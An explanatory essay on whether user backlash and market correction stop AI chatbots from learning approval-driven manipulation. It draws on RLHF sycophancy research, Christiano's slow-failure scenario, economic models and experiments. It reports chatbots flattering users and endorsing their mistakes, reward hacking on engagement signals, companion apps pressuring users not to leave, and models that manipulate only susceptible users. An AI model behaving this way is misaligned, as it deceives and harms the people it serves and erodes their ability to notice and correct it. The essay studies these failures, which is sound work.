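# Whether user backlash and market correction stop approval-driven AI manipulation in time

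## What approval-driven manipulation is and how a correction would work

Companies that build AI chatbots shape them partly by what users like, which can teach a chatbot to flatter, mislead or manipulate the people who use it. Approval-driven manipulation is influence that harms users' judgement or interests and arises because developers train or select a system for users' approval, whether or not anyone intended it. Optimists think users and markets stop it in time, because people notice that something is wrong and complain, leave or sue, and companies and governments then fix the product. The opposing view, the slow-failure claim, holds that corrections lag behind the manipulation and rely on measurements that it degrades, such as ratings, complaints and tests, so people lose control gradually and without a clear warning. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a well-known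 scenario of this sort in 2019.

### How approval enters a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a base model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Base models make poor assistants, so developers then train them on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward signal is any score that training pushes the model to raise.

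OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses several training signals at once. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, lists the considerations behind them: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. Measures of what users like are approval signals, such as thumbs-up clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and return visits.

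User approval also affects which version the company releases. OpenAI puts a candidate through test sets and safety checks, has its own experts talk to it, and then runs an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given the new version with that of users on the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This stage can favour flattery even if nobody has trained the model on clicks. If users prefer the more agreeable of two candidates, the A/B test counts in that candidate's favour.

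The answer a user rates highest can differ from the one that serves him. In a hypothetical case, a tenant whose boiler failed six weeks ago shows a chatbot a letter telling his landlord that he will pay no more rent until the boiler works, and asks whether the letter is any good. The chatbot could call the letter firm and well written and predict that the landlord will have to take notice. Or it could agree that the letter is clear, but warn that in many places a tenant who stops paying risks eviction even when the landlord is at fault, and suggest ringing an advice line before sending it. The tenant is angry and wants backing, so he gives the first answer a thumbs-up within a minute. If an eviction notice comes, it comes months later, and nobody connects it to his rating. He has rewarded sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user at the expense of truth or the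 user's interests.

How much clicks like his change a model depends on which answers earn the higher reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on people's preferences. In their idealised version, training reweights the probability of each answer y to a prompt x according to its reward r:

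π_β(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

π_start is the model before this stage, and β measures how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. Suppose the model initially backs the tenant in 30% of its answers, and every backing answer scores one point more than every cautious one. With β = 1, the odds of a backing answer grow by a factor of about 2.7, and its share rises from 30% to 54%. With β = 2, the share reaches 76%. If the cautious answers had scored one point more instead, β = 1 would have cut the share to 14%. The same training pressure can therefore make a model more candid or more flattering, depending on the reward.

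Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. For questions that voiced such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then drew several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose with the number of draws on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

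Human raters lean towards agreement too, though weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares the answers people chose with those they rejected in three public datasets. The chosen answer was more often the more validating one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, however, the margin was 23.4 points in votes from users of an open chatbot platform, while annotators recruited across five countries for another project leaned slightly the other way. The platform's voters more closely resemble people giving feedback in a commercial product.

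A good deal of sycophancy also appears before models are trained on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The finding may not carry over to larger commercial models. Also, more advanced models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the example answers used in fine-tuning, so approval may have influenced the tested models indirectly.

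Sycophancy and approval-driven manipulation therefore overlap but are not the same. Agreement that a model learned from its training text becomes approval-driven if user approval helps preserve it, for instance when a company releases the more agreeable of two versions because users reacted better to it. Companies can also make a model more agreeable after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

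### Visible flattery, unnoticed influence and intention

Users can see some of this influence. A user who is told that her weak poem is a masterpiece can discount the praise. The tenant can't do the same, because the fault in the answer he liked is a missing warning. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is working to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They consider it a likely precondition of manipulation, since influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips and other emotional pressure can be manipulative without being hidden. The objection seems right, and approval-driven manipulation, which is defined by its harm and origin, includes the visible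 kind. The difference still matters a great deal for correction, because people complain about what they can see.

A model may represent flattery and wrongful agreement separately. The French technology site Clubic, in *« Tu as raison »*, reports on work that four researchers presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026. They found separate representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the other two. If commercial chatbots work the same way, a company could respond to complaints about gushing praise by removing it, while the model kept endorsing its users' mistakes.

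A subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel was usually designed that way on purpose. Some chatbot developers have openly aimed for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a system that generated several candidate replies, scored them with a reward model built to increase engagement, and showed the user the highest-scoring one. Wanting engagement falls short of wanting to manipulate, but these developers deliberately chose what to maximise.

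Manipulation can also arise without such a plan. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent time on it. A system rewarded for engagement can learn that tactic without any engineer having thought of it. This makes blame harder to assign, since there is no record of a decision to exploit anyone. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that foreseeable harm could stand in for intention in such cases, as it does in negligence law.

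### The five steps of correction

Five things must happen for users, markets or governments to correct such a product: people notice an effect, trace it to the product and act on it; the company or the state responds; and the response addresses the cause. The correction lag is the time from the start of the harmful behaviour to a response that removes its cause. A long time may pass before anyone notices an effect, and an apology does not end the lag.

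Users fail to notice influence when it is pleasant, slow or hidden from them. The tenant, for example, sees only one conversation, and it went well. Surveys are of limited help because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people may be mistaken about what a system does, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

Tracing fails when harm comes late or has other plausible causes. If the tenant loses his flat, he will reasonably blame the landlord. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* reaches the same difficulty from theory. It uses a 2020 model by the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy measures only some of the things that matter. They proved that when resources are limited, maximising the proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level, because trading those things away always raises the proxy a little more. In Neth's toy case with two goods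 of equal worth, a world that starts with 3 units of each, worth 6 in all, ends with about 4.25 of the measured good and none of the other. A world that starts with 2 of each ends slightly better off, so whether maximising the proxy does harm depends on how much the world starts with.

Neth considers the obvious remedy of keeping watch and stopping as soon as things get worse. Optimists expect roughly this of users and companies. It requires knowing that things are getting worse and, to fix the right thing, knowing why. Neth thinks both are hard when effects are delayed or when unrelated events also make things worse.

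Besides suing, people can respond through backlash or market correction. Backlash is public complaint, protest or press criticism aimed at a product. Market correction is pressure on a company from customers who leave, refuse to pay or choose a rival. Neither starts if people enjoy what is harming them or depend on it, and switching achieves little if rival products flatter users just as much. Backlash can also push companies toward flattery, when users who liked an agreeable version protest against a franker one.

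A company's response depends on what it measures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a production trial in which developers trained a chatbot partly on the "Love" reactions users left on its messages, then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. The moderate version drew 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more, with the largest gains in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also showed reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. The developers spotted this, but a manager who looked only at the reaction count would have picked that version. Regulators have trouble getting access to the systems. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems are mostly proprietary and that companies have little reason to help outsiders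 prove something embarrassing.

Even a company willing to correct its model can miss the cause of a problem. In a harmless case, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded verbal habit, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered the data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the root cause, and employees noticed the goblin mentions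 again when they tested it.

Goblins are easy to spot, and OpenAI had no reason to keep them, but a habit of leaving out unwelcome warnings is harder to see and may raise ratings. If Yang and colleagues are right, models would also keep the habit of agreeing that they had already learned, even if the company switched off every approval signal.

### What "in time" means

A correction can go through all five steps and still come too late. It comes in time if it arrives both before serious, irreversible harm occurs and before the people and institutions that would correct the problem lose the ability to do so.

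For the first test, the kind of harm matters more than how many days the correction takes. A company can refund a subscription years later, but it cannot bring back someone who has died, and the tenant is unlikely to recover his flat. A week's delay may therefore be too long for one user while a year's delay does little harm to another, and the same correction can come in time for most people but too late for a few.

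The second test is whether people keep the capacity to correct problems. Correction depends on users who can tell a good answer from a pleasant one, engineers whose measurements still track what they care about, and journalists, courts and regulators who can get evidence. If the tenant, after a year of agreeable answers, asks the same chatbot whether its advice has been any good, or a regulator judges chatbots by satisfaction surveys, noticing and tracing stop working for the next problem as well as this one. This can happen without anyone suffering dramatic harm.

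The slow-failure claim is mainly a prediction that corrections will fail this second test. It is hard to check because a society that corrects its chatbots well and one that is slowly losing the ability to do so could look much alike for some years. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes where optimisation ends up but leaves open how fast it gets there. The separate steps of a correction are easier to examine. Researchers can test whether people recognise a flattering answer and whether a company's checks catch a version that its own experts distrust. They can also work out the lag in past cases from their dates.

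## The arguments for and against timely correction

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) did much to shape the slow-failure claim. It describes two dangers. In the first, AI systems get ever better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose their say over where society goes. In the second, some systems seek influence for themselves and eventually turn on the people who rely on them. Approval-driven manipulation belongs to the first danger and doesn't require a system with ambitions of its own.

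### Christiano's argument

The gradual story rests on five premises:

1. Trial and error favours goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob find out whether Alice deserves his vote gets no such quick result and has to understand what she is doing. Machine learning widens the gap, because it can search through far more strategies than a person can.
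2. Measures come apart from what they stand for as systems push harder on them. Profit reflects value to customers until manipulating customers pays better. Complaints about crime fall when the police do their job well, and they also fall when officers hide failures and discourage people from complaining.
3. For a while people repair the damage. They recognise the problem, choose a better measure and ban particular abuses.
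4. The repairs become too complicated for people to work out for themselves. They hand the job to systems that learn by trial and error, which again need a goal that is easy to measure. Large attempts at reform also meet resistance from the many systems still pursuing simple goals.
5. No single moment reveals the failure. People really do get richer for a time, so well-informed observers disagree about whether things are going well. The public senses that something is wrong, but its pushes for reform are badly aimed, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

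Developers who train a chatbot on user approval might correct it with a test for flattery. They can write the first such test themselves. If later tests need an AI judge, someone has to train the judge, and the easiest signal to train it on is whether people are satisfied with its verdicts.

Christiano and the optimists therefore both expect quick fixes in the early years, such as a company withdrawing a flattering chatbot within days, but they disagree about what comes later. His claim is hard to test now because quick fixes are consistent with both forecasts. To distinguish the forecasts, researchers could check whether fixes take longer as systems become more capable, and whether the people making the fixes come to depend on the measurements that went wrong in the first place.

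Early correction may even make things worse. Christiano, writing about influence-seeking AI systems, says a society that is good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one, and so never get the warning that would prompt a serious response. If the same is true of manipulation, quick fixes could keep each scandal small while companies kept rewarding their AI systems for winning approval.

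The argument depends mostly on Christiano's premise that the work of repair will outgrow what people can do. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes the same argument about training. Developers currently find and plug leaks by hand, while the optimisation that finds new leaks grows exponentially every year, so with present methods developers will eventually be unable to keep up. This assumes that developers' capacity stays fixed, but they can also use AI to look for leaks, and someone then has to check what it finds. Anyone can confirm that a model mentions goblins too often, but confirming that it leaves out warnings its users would have disliked requires someone who knows which warnings belonged there. For legal or medical questions, that means an expert reading a great many conversations. Christiano's premise looks strong where checking a repair is about as hard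 as judging the original behaviour, and weak where checking is easy.

A visible fault can also survive because people still find the product useful. In *How arguments for AI risk have changed over time*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah rejects the reassurance that people can fix misalignment early on. He argues that the fault may be apparent but hard to fix, and that a system that is "aligned enough" remains useful in the meantime. A chatbot that flatters its users but also writes their letters, debugs their code and explains their tax forms fits that description well.

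### The optimists' case

People have used powerful optimisers before. In the late 1940s George Dantzig, a mathematician with the US military, invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for finding the best mix of ingredients, routes or supplies within a set of limits. He later used it to plan his own diet. After working carefully on the data, he told his wife to feed him whatever diet the IBM 701 computer produced. The first one included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several more rounds went no better, so he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

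Optimists argue that people normally try a new method on every problem in reach, soon notice where its answers are absurd, and stop using it there. People used computers for problems that computers could solve and went on valuing love, honour and justice, although someone in 1950 might have worried that easy arithmetic would make society forget these values because nobody can enter them into a computer.

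A related objection is that the failure Christiano describes is gradual, so small signs of it should appear well before AI becomes very powerful, yet by 2019 companies had already deployed a good deal of machine learning without any obvious sign of it. The objection was fair then, although AI's role in the economy was still so small that the absence of an effect proved little. It is less persuasive now, because the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often favoured agreement with a user's mistake. The measure had diverged from its purpose in the way Christiano described, though this doesn't show that anyone is losing control.

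Optimists can also ask why measurability deserves special attention. Machine learning has had other weaknesses, such as a need for very large datasets and a poor grasp of cause and effect, and each would make progress uneven in its own way. For example, economists have a great deal of data on individual purchases but only a few hundred data points on any country's total output. AI might therefore advance the study of households much faster than the study of recessions, but nobody predicts a catastrophe because of that difference.

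The objection has some force, but the weakness that comes from training on a measurable target such as approval differs from the others. When a model reasons badly about causes, its mistakes reduce its approval, so users complain and training pushes against them. But pleasing people at the expense of the truth earns a model approval. Better technology should therefore reduce the other weaknesses, while greater skill makes this one worse as long as approval remains the target.

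The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI as a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They say inventions spread only as fast as organisations adopt them, usually over decades, which gives companies, courts and regulators time to learn. The argument applies better to AI in hospitals or power stations, where someone has to approve each use, than to chatbots, because a company can change a chatbot that people already use by replacing the model behind it, without any institution having to adopt anything. A normal technology can also be harmful. Electricity became safe only after people had written and enforced rules for it. Germano, Gomez and Sobbrio open a paper on digital platforms and political news by quoting Narayanan, who in 2023 traced many of social media's familiar problems fairly directly to optimising for engagement.

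The newest argument for timely correction comes from sociology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, with people depending more on AI and hardly ever organising against it. He thinks this is implausible because societies reflect on what is happening to them, form movements and fight. One of the mechanisms he lists is reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed, which a user might feel on discovering that a chatbot had been manipulating her.

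Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. His example is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. By the same logic, a public that expects AI to manipulate it could rebel before the manipulation has done much damage, so correction might come without any lag.

The bank run example also supports the case against timely correction, because if people act on their interpretations, a system that shapes those interpretations also shapes whether they act. Jedlička lists attachment alongside reactance, and attached users may defend the product that harms them. He is right that a forecast that omits resistance deserves less confidence, but he has not shown that resistance would address the cause of the manipulation. Christiano also expects popular movements, but thinks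 they will fail to address it.

### When the output changes the judge

Dantzig could see without the computer's help that nobody can drink 500 gallons of vinegar, and he checked the menu before following it. His reaction also played no part in the calculation, so each new answer was as likely to look ridiculous as the one before.

Suppose instead that a program proposes menus to thousands of people and keeps those that earn the most praise. The vinegar menu disappears in the first round, before anyone complains. The remaining menus contain food that people enjoy, which may be too salty and too sweet, but nothing on them looks absurd. Dantzig's own repairs would lead to a similar result if he kept going long enough, because striking off whatever looks ridiculous removes only the faults he can see. The diet story is therefore a good analogy for gushing praise, which users can recognise and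 mock, but a poor one for the tenant's letter from the previous section, where the better-liked answer had no visible fault.

The judge's standards can shift as well. Imagine a news service that trains a system to show people as many articles as possible that they will label "unbiased". The system can do this by finding balanced articles, or by first showing a few very slanted ones that make the rest look fair by comparison. Suppose a reader calls an article unbiased if its bias, on a scale from 0 to 10, is below the average of those she has seen. Five articles at 4 and five at 6 give an average of 5, so she labels five of them unbiased. Adding three articles at 10 raises the average to about 6.2, so she labels all ten of the original articles unbiased, and the system doubles its score by giving her a more biased feed.

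A system that tries things at random and repeats whatever scores well could start producing the slanted articles without any model of the reader or any plan to deceive her. Manipulation could therefore appear before AI is clever enough to alarm everyone.

The example applies only if the reader's later judgements affect what the system does next. A program trained on a fixed set of articles that people have already labelled cannot change those labels.

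Chatbots fall somewhere between the two. When a developer collects ratings once and trains a model on them, the model can exploit mistakes in the ratings but can't change the raters' taste. A feedback loop forms when the developer releases the model, gathers new ratings from people who have used it for months, and trains or selects the next version on those. By then, users accustomed to praise may rate an ordinary answer as cold. A company can weaken this loop by paying people who don't use its product to rate the answers, since the product hasn't shifted their standards. This costs more than counting clicks, and it gets harder as fewer people remain who have never used a chatbot.

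People's power can shift as well as their tastes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why society's large systems serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to do the work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. The two figures are connected because consumers get most of their spending money from work.

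Market correction depends on customers taking their money with them when they leave. If AI came to do most cognitive work, Kulveit and colleagues argue, wages would shrink as a share of the economy and boycotts would have less effect, even if the people boycotting understood what was wrong. Consumers might also rely on AI systems for product recommendations, in which case a user thinking of leaving a chatbot could end up asking a chatbot to suggest a replacement.

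They also address the objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop it. They argue that each remedy relies on a system under the same pressure. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit on influencing the state and public opinion. As total output grew, people could become richer in absolute terms while their share of influence fell, so prosperity would hide the change. Their scenario includes opposition, but they predict that it will lose, so Jedlička's complaint that such scenarios leave out opposition is only partly fair to theirs.

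The argument of Kulveit and colleagues depends on AI replacing people across nearly all cognitive work, which is a large assumption. Defenders of Christiano sometimes need a similar one. They can answer the diet story by saying that his scenario applies only when AI runs most of the economy, which has never happened. But this restriction also weakens any evidence in his favour, because a flattering chatbot in an economy that people still run would show little about an economy run mostly by AI.

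Readers of Christiano also differ on what failure would feel like. Some imagine a world in which everybody lives well, with love, friendship and justice intact, but has lost the power to choose the future. Ordinary users in that world may find nothing they want a company to fix. Others imagine daily life getting worse while the statistics look good. Users would then have something to complain about, so backlash has a chance.

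### When customers discipline sellers

The optimists' case depends on customers punishing bad products, and economists have worked out some of the conditions under which they do. Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Market correction is a form of exit, and backlash is mostly voice.

Exit works if customers notice the decline and have somewhere better to go, and if the company feels the loss in time and can work out the reason. Hirschman thought a mixture of alert and inert customers suits a company best. The alert ones leave, which warns the company, while the inert ones keep paying, which gives it the means to recover. The inert customers then benefit from the improvement too. This works only if everybody gets the same product. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user,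 and experimenters have already trained models that manipulate only the minority of users on whom it works, so alert users of such a system would see no manipulation to report.

Departures can also mislead a company that trains on approval. Suppose that 60 of a chatbot's 100 users like being flattered and 40 dislike it. If half of those who dislike it leave, the share of users who like flattery rises from 60% to 75%, and the next round of ratings favours it more strongly. Losing a fifth of its customers ought to worry the company, but it would draw the wrong remedy from its ratings. Complaints might help more than departures because they give reasons. If rivals have the same fault, dissatisfied customers may simply move between them, so that each company gains roughly as many as it loses.

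O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025) explain in *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs* when low quality is harmless. A cheap ballpoint pen is fine if it meets any basic regulations and the buyer knows what she is getting. When buyers can judge quality and have alternatives, a seller will make an improvement that is worth more to them than it costs, and charge for it. If Coca-Cola announced that it had sacked all its drink testers, people would switch to Pepsi.

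O'Grady and Scott Morton think that large digital platforms meet neither condition. Users of a dominant platform have no real alternative, so they must put up with it or give up the service altogether. Studies suggest that some social media users feel trapped. Users also struggle to judge quality because they can't compare the service with versions they weren't given, such as one with fewer advertisements or different moderation. Harm to their mental health is hard to observe and even harder to trace to a design decision. Governments have similar trouble judging a new product because there is little research on possible harms and often no agency with the right expertise.

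Their account applies only partly to chatbots. Several companies compete to supply chatbots, so a lack of rivals explains less than it does for social media. Their argument about cost also fits less well, because keeping a platform safe often requires moderators and fact-checkers, whose total wages rise with the amount of material, whereas a franker chatbot costs roughly as much to run as a flattering one. The main disadvantage of candour is lost approval. Quality is about as hard to judge for chatbots as for social media, and the quality of advice may be even harder to judge.

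O'Grady and Scott Morton also infer that better quality would reduce platforms' profits, because otherwise the platforms would have supplied it already. This assumes that companies know which improvements their customers would value. Some optimists dispute that, and think companies lack good measurements more than good incentives. They expect companies would adopt a well-tested measure of benefit to users even if it slowed short-term growth somewhat, and cite Twitter's invitation to researchers to find ways of measuring the health of its conversations. If they are right, research could greatly speed up correction without any change in the law. But the measure would have to be hard to game, which is the difficulty Christiano starts from.

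Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge them. She can inspect a coat before paying for it, and she learns whether a restaurant is good by eating there. Other products, called credence goods, remain hard to judge even after use. A driver whose garage has replaced a part may never know whether the old one would have lasted, because the car runs either way. The prospect of repeat business pushes restaurants to serve good food, but it gives a garage much less reason to be honest.

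Markets in credence goods can still work reasonably well if an outsider can check the result, if the seller has to pay when things go wrong, or if a second opinion is cheap. A chatbot sells several kinds of good. A recipe is like a restaurant meal, because the cook soon finds out whether it is any good. The tenant's legal advice is a credence good, because even if he is evicted, he may not know whether better advice would have prevented it. He could get a second opinion from another chatbot in seconds, much faster than a driver could get one from another garage, but it would be worth little if that chatbot's developers had also trained it to please him. Liability would help more, provided he could show what the chatbot had told him and that it made a difference.

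Competition can also fail when buyers could in principle learn everything. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed this with a model of hidden charges. For example, hotels might spend 100 on each room and charge 40 for parking that costs them nothing. Half the guests don't think about parking until they arrive, and then pay the charge. The other half know about it and avoid it by spending 10 on a taxi. Competition pushes the room price down to 80, because hotels expect to make an average of 20 per guest on parking. The unaware guests pay 120 in total and the careful ones pay 90.

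Suppose an honest hotel opens, explains its rivals' trick to everyone, and charges 100 with parking included. Careful guests ignore it because they pay only 90 in total at a rival. Unaware guests who read the explanation become careful and book the room at 80 as well. The honest hotel wins no customers, so no hotel has a reason to explain the trick. The trick survives if the share of unaware buyers multiplied by the hidden charge exceeds what it costs an aware buyer to avoid it. Here the first figure is 0.5 × 40 = 20 and the second is 10. If only a fifth of guests were unaware, the first figure would be 8 and the cheapest room would cost 92. Careful guests would then pay 102 at a tricky hotel, so they would move to the honest one.

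The parking-fee model may also apply to flattery. Suppose that users who enjoy flattery subscribe for longer, and that this extra income keeps prices down. A wary user can easily tell the chatbot to be blunt, or take its praise less seriously. She then gets a cheap product that less wary users have helped to pay for, and has no reason to look for a franker one at a higher price. The analogy holds only if awareness protects her. If the chatbot drops the compliments when told to be blunt but still agrees with her when she is wrong, she is in the same position as the guests who don't know about the fee.

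George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue more broadly that in a competitive market somebody will take any opportunity for profit, including profit from people's weaknesses. If one company declines to exploit a weakness, another will, provided that the weakness persists, exploiting it is profitable, and neither law nor reputation makes it too expensive. They offer this as a general way of thinking about markets, without a formula for how much exploitation to expect or how soon. They also credit the regulators, campaigners and businesspeople who resist such exploitation. For chatbots, the claim implies that one developer's restraint won't protect users for long unless customers reward it or something obliges rivals to match it.

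### A simple model of the lag

The speed of correction matters whether or not competition eventually pushes services towards what is best for users. An optimist could accept all the points above and still believe that it does, though the hotel example casts doubt on this. The economic models above leave out time, so the following simple calculation includes it, using illustrative numbers.

Let the strength of a manipulative effect double every d months, and let L be the correction lag. By the time the fix arrives, the strength has grown by a factor of

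2^(L/d)

If d is 4 months, a lag of five days gives a growth factor of about 1.03, and a lag of 18 months gives about 23. If d is 24 months, the 18-month lag gives only about 1.7. The danger therefore depends on the ratio of L to d, and the same slow response that is dangerous when d is 4 months is close to harmless when d is 24 months.

A correction rarely removes an effect completely. Suppose that each fix removes a share r of the strength and that the same growth then starts again. The effect stays under control only if each fix removes at least as much as the lag added, which requires

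r ≥ 1 − 2^(−L/d)

| Doubling time d | Correction lag L | Growth before the fix | Share each fix must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 days | about 1.03 times | about 3% |
| 4 months | 18 months | about 23 times | about 96% |
| 24 months | 5 days | about 1.005 times | about 0.5% |
| 24 months | 18 months | about 1.7 times | about 41% |

A company can get by with clumsy repairs if the lag is short, but with an 18-month lag and fast growth it has to get nearly everything right each time.

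Under this model, if harm became irreversible once an effect reached ten times its starting strength, a correction would have to arrive within about 3.3 doubling times. That is about 13 months if d is 4 months, and more than six and a half years if d is 24 months.

Nobody has measured d for manipulation. Researchers have estimated doubling times for other AI abilities, but those can't be used in its place. A model that becomes twice as capable at programming has not necessarily become twice as good at changing what people believe, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that ability. The strength of manipulation also depends on its targets, who may grow warier or more attached with experience, and on how hard companies push for approval, which they can increase or reduce for business reasons.

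Harm also may not double steadily. It could level off, because people will believe only so much and spend only so many hours with a chatbot. If it levels off at a low level, a long lag exposes users to more months of the same harm without making the harm much stronger. Chatbots also change through releases. An update can make a model more flattering overnight, but the model then stays about the same until the next update, so total harm in that period grows roughly in proportion to the lag.

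L may also change, which bears on the main disagreement. Christiano's premises imply that L grows as manipulation becomes stronger, because strong manipulation is harder to recognise and the people repairing it rely on measures it has distorted. Optimists think L shrinks with practice, as companies add tests and journalists and courts learn what to look for. If d were 4 months and L grew from five days to 18 months over several rounds, repairs that were fast enough at the start would be far too slow by the end.

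Values of L taken from past corrections are biased because they come only from faults that somebody noticed and fixed. Averaging them leaves out the faults that nobody has noticed yet, whose lags are still growing.

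## Experiments on whether people notice and reject flattering AI

How long a chatbot's fault lasts depends first on whether users can recognise it. Researchers can test this by giving some volunteers flattering answers and others franker ones, and comparing their reactions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University did this with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, after measuring how often commercial chatbots side with their users. *Science* published the study in March 2026, and a preprint from October 2025 had covered two of the three experiments with almost the same figures.

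### Advice about quarrels

The Stanford team sent three sets of messages to 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and counted how often the answers explicitly approved of the user's past or planned actions. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. Another 2,000 messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on whether the poster behaved badly. The researchers used only posts where the vote went against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third set described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models approved of 47% of them.

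The study's best-known figure is that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do. This makes most sense as a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Reddit voters' judgements may not be typical, but the pattern held when the researchers used those of paid online workers instead.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from that forum. They read a reply that either backed their conduct or disagreed with it, then rated on seven-point scales how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. In the third, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a live chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot's agreeable version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table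 shows how much the ratings differed between participants who got agreement and those who got disagreement.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Own past quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

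The effect was smaller for people's own quarrels, perhaps because participants knew far more about those quarrels than the chatbot did. The effect also appeared in participants' letters to the other person. After a disagreeing reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

Replies that agreed with people made them less willing to apologise. People still rated those replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser 6–9% more, and were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions.

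Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human style and others in a flat, machine-like one, and found no significant difference in how far they changed people's judgement. So a company that responded to complaints about gushing by making its chatbot sound drier would remove what users had noticed without reducing the chatbot's influence on them. People trusted the same reply less and thought it worse when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it swayed them just as much.

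Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Participants also rated the agreeing and disagreeing AI equally objective, so a general belief that chatbots flatter did not help them recognise flattery in the responses they rated. The wording may be one reason they missed it. When a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model called the behaviour unconventional and described it as a sincere attempt to understand the relationship, without saying the user was right.

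These experiments offer evidence about the first step of correction, noticing, and a hint about the third, acting, because people said they would return to the adviser that misled them. The experiments can't show whether anyone learns from the outcome, because the session ended before a neglected friend could stop answering messages. A person who lost a friend that way might come to distrust the chatbot or might blame the friend.

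### Goodbyes from companion apps

When an AI takes the user's side in a quarrel, the flattery is hard to spot because it resembles good advice. Pressure to stay in a conversation is easier to see, so it is a better test of whether people resist manipulation they notice. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer an AI character as a friend or partner. They had a language model play the user and say goodbye 200 times to each of six apps. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure 37% of the time on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

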